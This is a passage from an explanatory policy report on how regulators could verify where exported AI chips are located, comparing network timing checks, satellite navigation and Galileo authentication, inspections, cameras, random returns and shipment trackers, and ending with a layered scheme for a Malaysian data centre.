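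To base this choice on data, the verifier needs results from machines whose locations it already knows. *Disjoint in Name Only* proposes this kind of test for deciding whether two internet paths share a route. It would try tolerances of 0.2, 0.5 and 1 ms on pairs of paths with different endpoints, then keep the largest tolerance that wrongly matched no more than 20% of the pairs. A chip check would need a much lower error rate, since 20% would mean 19,800 false alarms in this fleet.

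Tests on machines known to be honest can measure only the false-alarm rate. To estimate how often the check misses diverted chips, someone would have to put test chips in restricted countries, or simulate them, and try to beat the check with fast private lines. A threshold based only on honest machines would tend to be too loose.

The verifier could also use two thresholds, clearing a chip only if its reply arrives within the physical limit and using a higher limit to decide how urgently to investigate the rest. If the landmark is 600 km from the border, a reply within 6 ms would clear the chip. A reply between 6 and 12 ms would lead to another check, and a slower reply or none at all would lead to both another check and a message to the operator. This would reduce the number of inquiries to operators without clearing any chip on weaker evidence.

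### A graduated response

Cheap steps should come first, because they will explain many of the failures:

1. *Repeat the check* over several days, including quiet hours. This should deal with most congestion and short outages.
2. *Use another landmark*, preferably one that is closer to the site and reaches it by a different cable. If the chip passes at a physical limit, the verifier can clear it immediately.
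3. *Inspect the route.* A traceroute lists the routers that answer along the way, and the internet provider can confirm a detour or a recent change.
4. *Ask the operator* about repairs, sales, firewall settings and software updates. Avellar and Grunewald propose that BIS could ask the owner to start a check, which would also show whether a silent chip still works.
5. *Inspect the site*, by video or in person, if the explanation does not hold up.

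Brass and Aarne warn that it would be very difficult to tell from the measurements alone whether the network or deliberate interference caused a poor location estimate. Steps 3 and 4 therefore matter even when the verifier has plenty of timing data. An operator's explanation is most useful when someone else, such as the internet provider or the buyer of a resold chip, can confirm it.

The process needs a deadline, since a smuggler can claim a firewall problem as easily as an honest operator can. Two weeks might be reasonable for a late reply. A batch of chips that all went silent on the same day would justify a quicker visit, because the owner might be shipping them abroad.

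If a permanently bad route is causing the failures, the best remedy is a closer landmark or a better connection. If the system were set to ignore failures from that site, someone could divert chips from it without raising an alarm.

### The cost of being wrong

When a flag only opens an inquiry, a false alarm mainly takes up investigators' time. If each took one investigator two hours, 4,950 false alarms would take 9,900 hours, or a year's work for five or six people. Grouping the alarms by site would reduce the work considerably.

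Honest operators would also have to spend time on false alarms, and the burden might fall mostly on countries that have poor internet connections or are close to a restricted border. Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia systems in Malaysia, told Martin that the November licensing rules could end up "vilifying an entire region". A location check with many false alarms in Southeast Asia could cause similar resentment.

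False alarms do much more harm if a failed check disables the chip. At a 5% false-alarm rate, 4,950 properly located chips would stop working. Even a 0.1% rate could be disruptive, because large training jobs use many chips together and often have to restart from a saved point when one stops working. At that rate, if errors were independent, a job on 1,000 chips would have a 63% chance of losing at least one in a single round of checks. If errors clustered by site, most jobs would be unaffected, but a few would lose all their chips at once.

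Tao Burga said in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* that whoever controlled a remote shutdown might use it even when the location data were inconsistent. Sharing that control among several parties, he added, might give untrusted people access. He thinks verification alone adds little risk of this kind.

The Chip Security Act does not require a shutdown. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that supports the bill, quotes a clause saying that the bill does not require mechanisms that "may hinder the capability or functionality" of a chip, such as a kill switch or geofencing (disabling a chip outside an approved area). The group says the bill forbids these mechanisms, but the quoted clause only says they are not required, so a chip maker might still be free to add one.

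Fleet Intelligence cannot disable a GPU, but a flag could still seriously harm a cloud company that depends on new Nvidia chips. Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026) reports that using the software is becoming a purchase requirement for neoclouds outside the United States. If Nvidia also refused to sell more chips to any operator that failed a check, one false alarm could hurt the operator more than having a few servers shut down.

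## Other ways to establish where a chip is

A late reply does not establish a chip's location, and a chip in a crate cannot reply at all. Other methods can fill these gaps, and some are far more precise than timing. But most rely on something the owner controls, such as an antenna, a network connection or a label.

### Satellite navigation

Satellites in GPS and similar systems, such as the EU's Galileo, broadcast their positions and the time. A receiver uses the arrival times of signals from at least four satellites to calculate its position and correct its clock. IAPS puts the precision at about 3 to 100 m. That would be enough to tell a data centre in Singapore from one across the strait in Johor, which timing over an ordinary network cannot do.

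The signals are weak, and IAPS doubts that chips inside a data centre could receive them consistently through so much metal and radio interference. Chip makers would probably also prefer not to use scarce chip space for a receiver. The practical alternative is an antenna on the roof, with a cable to a receiver in the server room. But this gives the antenna's position, so the verifier would still need proof that the chip was at the other end of the cable.

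Spoofing, or faking the signals, is a more serious problem. Ordinary GPS signals carry no signature, so anyone with a suitable transmitter can imitate them. IAPS cites an attack that cost researchers about $200. In another, University of Texas researchers steered an $80 million yacht off course without its instruments showing anything wrong.

Attaching a GPS receiver to secure hardware does not prevent location spoofing, because an attacker can fake the signal without touching the receiver (Meyer zum Felde, Reding and Lux, 2023). This would be especially easy for the owner of a smuggled chip, because the receiver would be in the owner's own building. Their system, *D-GATE*, which controls where companies process shared data, uses network delays instead.

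Military satellite signals are encrypted, but civilian data centres cannot use them. Some receivers can detect spoofing, but IAPS notes that they typically need extra hardware, such as several antennas or a gyroscope.

### What Galileo's authentication proves

Since 24 July 2025, Galileo has offered a partial remedy called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA). It works like this:

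1. A satellite broadcasts its navigation message with a *tag*, a short code calculated from the message and a secret key.
2. The receiver stores the message and the tag.
3. The satellite broadcasts the key later.
4. The receiver checks that the key is genuine, recalculates the tag and compares it with the stored one.

The tag has 40 bits, so a random guess has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching. Once the key is public, anyone can forge a message, so the receiver needs a roughly correct clock to reject messages that arrive too late. The receiver does not need a secret key of its own, as *OSNMA definition, status and future developments* (Simon, 2026) explains, but the public keys it stores must be protected from tampering.

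OSNMA is now in ordinary use. The European Space Agency (ESA, 2025) says that the service is free and covers almost the whole world, and that many receivers need only new software to use it. *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (European GNSS Service Centre, 2026) reports that trucks and buses newly registered in the EU since December 2025 must have an OSNMA-capable tachograph, a device that records driving. It also acknowledges that OSNMA neither prevents spoofing nor protects against jamming.

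OSNMA proves that the navigation message came from Galileo and that nobody has changed it. But a receiver calculates its position from the signals' arrival times, which OSNMA does not authenticate. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (2026), a paper on simulating Galileo's next authentication service, describes how an attacker can retransmit the signal with the genuine message but altered timing. The message still passes OSNMA's check, but the receiver calculates a false position.

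OSNMA, which authenticates Galileo's navigation messages, is meant to protect an honest user from outsiders, but in an export check the user may be the one faking the location. The messages and keys are public, so having a copy does not prove where it was received. A regulator would need a tamper-resistant receiver that signs its calculated position, and some way to tie that receiver to the chip.

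Galileo's Signal Authentication Service should make it much harder to fake the arrival times. The satellites encrypt part of the signal that receivers use to measure distance. A receiver records this signal and downloads a file that it can unlock only with a future OSNMA key. When the satellites publish the key, the receiver unlocks the file and compares it with its recording. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) reports that testing began on 3 December 2025 and that the whole constellation was due to encrypt this signal within 2026. In July 2026, the centre still described the service as a future addition.

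Even this would not stop an owner from relaying genuine signals. Suppose an antenna in Kuala Lumpur forwards everything it receives to a chip in Shanghai, about 3,750 km away. The satellites' signals all arrive late by the same amount. The receiver treats a shared delay as an error in its own clock, so it calculates the antenna's position in Kuala Lumpur.

An independent clock could reveal the extra delay, and O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting a secure one near the chip. The clock would have to be accurate, because light covers 3,750 km in 12.5 ms. A clock that was wrong by one part in a million would drift by that much time in about three and a half hours. A landmark could keep correcting the clock, but the round-trip time of that exchange would already put an upper limit on the chip's distance from the landmark.

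### Network records

An internet address database matches each address to a country and often a city. A verifier can look up an address in less than a second, without the owner's help. But the lookup can give the wrong location for a chip, because a relay in Kuala Lumpur can give a server in Shanghai a Malaysian address. The relay cannot speed up the signed reply that delay-based verification times.

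A case from October 2026 shows both the value and the weakness of these records. The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026) reports that Lava, a security company, found 4,724 Nvidia GPUs at internet addresses that databases place in China. They included 32 B300s, a recent model that needs a US licence for export to China. The operators had left monitoring pages open to the internet, which listed each GPU's model and unique identifier.

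Lava warned that the addresses were not definitive, because traffic can pass through China while the hardware is elsewhere, and that the finding did not establish a violation. The identifiers were also unsigned, so somebody could have invented them. Still, the finding was a good lead for investigators, who could compare the identifiers with sales records. It also covered chips whose owners had never agreed to a location check, which a signed timing exchange cannot cover.

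According to O'Gara and colleagues, route traces and internet providers' records can help explain a failed check, but they too are insufficient on their own. The provider's records are probably the better evidence because they do not come from the owner, though a provider could collude with the owner.

Nearby Wi-Fi routers and mobile masts can give a much more precise position, to about 50 to 500 m in cities according to IAPS. A device with an antenna reports which ones are in range, and a service looks up where they are. AI chips have no such antenna, and adding one would raise the same problems as adding a GPS receiver. An owner could also make a chip in Shanghai appear to be in Kuala Lumpur by giving nearby routers the same names as routers there. IAPS cites a demonstration of this kind of spoofing that cost less than $120.

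A phone company can instead calculate a device's position from its own masts. This is harder to fake because a mast has a limited range, so a working connection means the modem is nearby. But a modem in Kuala Lumpur can forward messages to a chip in Shanghai, and nobody would notice without timing the messages.

Short-range radio tags, like those in passports and payment cards, work from about 1 cm to 100 m. They could show that a server was close to a particular reader, but somebody would have to install and protect readers in every data centre.

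### Timed links to satellites

Satellites can also take part in a two-way exchange. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions, one with landmarks on the satellites and another with landmarks on the ground that reach the chip through a satellite link. Both measure how long the chip takes to answer a challenge, but they avoid long cable routes. The radio signal travels to the satellite in nearly a straight line, at almost the speed of light in a vacuum.

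O'Gara and colleagues do not estimate the precision, but the geometry gives some idea. Suppose a landmark on a satellite 550 km above the ground times a chip, and the reply takes 0.1 ms longer than the signal needs. The distance bound is then 15 km too long. The effect on the ground depends on where the satellite is:

| Excess delay | Satellite directly above the chip | Satellite above a point 1,000 km to the west |
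|---|---|---|
| 0.1 ms | The chip could be up to 124 km away in any direction | The chip could be up to 16 km farther east |
| 1 ms | The chip could be up to 415 km away in any direction | The chip could be up to 161 km farther east |

A satellite overhead therefore helps little. Several satellites low in the sky, on different sides of the chip, would work much better. They could show that a chip in Gdańsk was not in Russia, about 60 km away, if the excess were 0.1 ms, but not if it were 1 ms. The time a GPU takes to sign would thus matter as much as it does for measurements from the ground.

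The owner would have to install an antenna, and the verifier would have to pay for access to the satellites. O'Gara and colleagues think the expense might be worthwhile near restricted borders. In 2024, IAPS knew of no working system that timed signals to dedicated satellite dishes in data centres.

### Inspections and video checks

Avellar and Grunewald compare several checks that rely on people. In an on-site inspection, the company first sends its export licence, a list of serial numbers, a plan of the racks and its delivery records. The inspectors then compare a random sample of chips with the list, test whether the equipment works and photograph it. They know exactly which building the inspected chips are in, and they can check chips in storage or in a data centre with no internet connection.

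In the 2026 Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the defendants showed inspectors dummy servers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm. Avellar and Grunewald recommend that companies name their representatives in advance, so that inspectors can check their credentials on arrival.

Fixed cameras can watch the racks between visits. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) already monitors nuclear material with cameras whose housings reveal tampering. For AI chips, Avellar and Grunewald propose cameras that sign their footage with a key stored in their hardware. Each camera would also be in view of another, which would record any attempt to cover or move it. The footage could show, for example, somebody removing the GPUs and leaving the host server in place, which timing the host would miss.

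The main danger is a fake video feed, which AI can now generate in real time. Avellar and Grunewald suggest asking staff to perform unexpected actions during a session. They also mention laser scanners, which the nuclear industry uses to detect movement around guarded items. With scanners added, an owner would have to defeat two different systems at once.

In a directed video walkthrough, a staff member carries a camera through the data centre while an auditor gives instructions. The auditor might ask them to show the outside of the building, open a particular rack, or hold up a code. This method suits sites without fixed cameras, and auditors can also use it to follow up a suspicious result from another check.

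Avellar and Grunewald also want the video to carry signed location data. If those data come from satellite navigation, the owner can spoof them, so a convincing video of the wrong building could carry a signed but false location. Showing recognisable surroundings would help, as would a timed exchange with a few of the chips shown on camera.

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tamper-evident cameras and says that satellite images could easily reveal undeclared data centres. This seems too optimistic, because images may show a large building with heavy cooling equipment but not which chips are inside or who owns them, and a few hundred chips can fit in an ordinary building. Avellar and Grunewald are more cautious, pointing out that the IAEA failed to detect Iraq's secret nuclear weapons programme partly because it initially relied on inspecting individual facilities.

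### Returning randomly chosen chips

A regulator can also ask the owner to send in particular chips. Under Avellar and Grunewald's proposal, BIS would choose serial numbers at random from a central registry, and the owner would have 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. Staff would check whether each chip was fake or had a swapped label, then return it. To limit disruption, BIS could lend the owner replacements.

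Avellar and Grunewald argue that random returns would not be a great burden, because data centres already replace broken chips, at a rate of about 0.45% a year in the study of 1,056 GPUs. They expect the returns to add only a small fraction to that number.

A small fraction may not catch much, however. If an owner has diverted a share *d* of a large fleet and BIS requests *n* chips, the chance of requesting at least one diverted chip is

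1 − (1 − *d*)^*n*

At the same replacement rate, an owner with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year. If the owner had diverted 5% of its GPUs, five requests would have only a 23% chance of including a diverted one, while 45 would have a 90% chance. Checking this owner reliably would therefore roughly double the number of GPUs staff remove each year, to about 90, which still seems manageable.

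The deadline also leaves some room for cheating. A direct flight from Shanghai to Kuala Lumpur takes about five and a half hours, so an owner who heard of a request in the morning might be able to fly the chip back that day. Avellar and Grunewald would require owners to use an established shipping company, which makes it harder to send a chip from the wrong country, but an owner could still bring it back first. Doing this repeatedly would risk customs noticing.

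### How Avellar and Grunewald rate the checks

| Check | Already in use? | Effectiveness | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Yes | High | Invasive |
| Fixed cameras | Similar checks exist | Medium | Relatively invasive, only during set-up |
| Directed video walkthrough | Similar checks exist | Medium | Relatively invasive |
| Random returns | No | High | Relatively invasive |
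| Delay measurement | No | High | Not invasive |

A "high" rating means state-linked buyers, shell companies and smuggling brokers would all find the check difficult to evade. A "medium" rating means a sophisticated adversary could evade it. Avellar and Grunewald say the ratings reflect their own judgement, not tests.

The high rating for delay measurement looks generous, because the same paper acknowledges that an owner could use dark fibre to make a chip appear to be somewhere else, and a state-linked buyer could probably afford it. The rating for on-site inspections is easier to accept, if inspectors have each chip sign a challenge instead of relying on its label.

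### Trackers in shipments

A small battery-powered tracker can show where a chip is during shipping, before anyone switches the chip on. These trackers typically find their position by satellite navigation or from mobile masts, and report it over a mobile network.

US authorities have secretly put trackers in some shipments they considered likely to reach China, according to unnamed sources in a Reuters report that Tom's Hardware summarised in August 2025. Some trackers were in the packaging and others were inside Dell and Super Micro servers. Agents usually need a court order for this, but export enforcement officials can sometimes use administrative approval. Nvidia said it does not install secret tracking devices in its products.

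A tracker shows the route a shipment takes, which could help investigators identify the warehouses and companies involved. But smugglers can leave the tracker behind when they repack the servers, and it then no longer shows where the chips are. Some of the trackers were as large as a smartphone. In one smuggling case, court documents quoted a suspect telling accomplices to look out for trackers.

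Customs searches can also stop a diversion in transit. On 15 October 2026, Malaysian officials found 30 servers with advanced AI chips at Kuala Lumpur's international airport, in a shipment declared as ordinary electronics. Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia seizes $12 million worth of advanced AI chips* reports that the servers had come from another Asian country and were about to leave for a third country.

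### The methods compared

| Method | Precision | Hardware needed | Burden on the operator | Stage covered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delay measurement | 10–1,000 km | Landmarks, and probably no new chip hardware | Low | Installed and online |
| Satellite navigation | 3–100 m, for the antenna | Receiver, roof antenna and secure clock | Moderate | Installed |
| Internet address records | Country or city, but unreliable | None | None | Online |
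| Wi-Fi and mobile masts | 50–500 m, for the antenna | Antenna or modem | Moderate | Installed |
| Timed satellite link | Perhaps tens to hundreds of km | Antenna and access to satellites | Moderate | Installed |
| On-site inspection | The exact building | None | High during the visit | Stored or installed |
| Fixed cameras | The exact rack, if the feed is genuine | Tamper-evident cameras | High at first, then low | Stored or installed |
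| Directed video walkthrough | The exact rack, if the feed is genuine | Camera that signs its video | Moderate | Stored or installed |
| Random returns | Within one or two days' travel of the collection point | None on site | Moderate | Stored or installed |
| Shipment tracker | Metres to hundreds of metres, for the tracker | Battery-powered tracker | Almost none | In transit |

### A layered scheme for a data centre in Malaysia

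Suppose a Malaysian company wants to install 10,000 Nvidia GPUs near Kuala Lumpur. The November 2026 rules require a BIS licence for this, with an exception for users that have their own or their parent company's headquarters in the United States, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. BIS could therefore make the checks a condition of the licence:

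1. *Before export*, the seller gives BIS the serial number and public key of every GPU. BIS compares this list with the company's import records. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).
2. *During shipping*, a few crates carry hidden trackers. Every GPU must sign its first challenge within 60 days of delivery.
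3. *After installation*, inspectors choose 59 GPUs at random and have each one sign a challenge. If 5% of the GPUs were dummies, the inspectors would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.
4. *Every day*, a landmark in Kuala Lumpur times the servers. A reply within 12.3 ms rules out China even at the speed of light in a vacuum.
5. *Every year*, BIS asks for 45 randomly chosen GPUs.
6. *If a group of GPUs goes silent or answers late*, an auditor directs a video walkthrough the next day, and inspectors visit if it does not explain the problem.

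The serial numbers alone would help mainly after a chip has been diverted. In November 2026, the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte used serial numbers to trace servers reportedly found in Shanghai to a Malaysian customer, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan's Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte had shipped the servers about a year earlier and learned of the problem only because Bloomberg had found their serial numbers in Chinese documents.

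Suppose somebody diverts 500 of the GPUs. If smugglers take them from the airport, a tracker might reveal the route. Even if the smugglers find the tracker, all 500 GPUs will miss the 60-day deadline. If the company installs the servers and later moves some to Shanghai, their replies will take at least 25 ms, and the landmark will fail to clear them the next day.

The daily check would miss the diversion if the company sent only the GPUs to Shanghai and left the host servers in Kuala Lumpur to answer the timed messages. But there would be a 90% chance that at least one missing GPU would be selected for a random return within a year, and the company would have to get it back to Kuala Lumpur within two days. For a high-risk site, BIS could also require cameras on the racks.

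None of these checks would reveal a Chinese customer renting the GPUs over the internet, so BIS would still have to examine the company's customer records.
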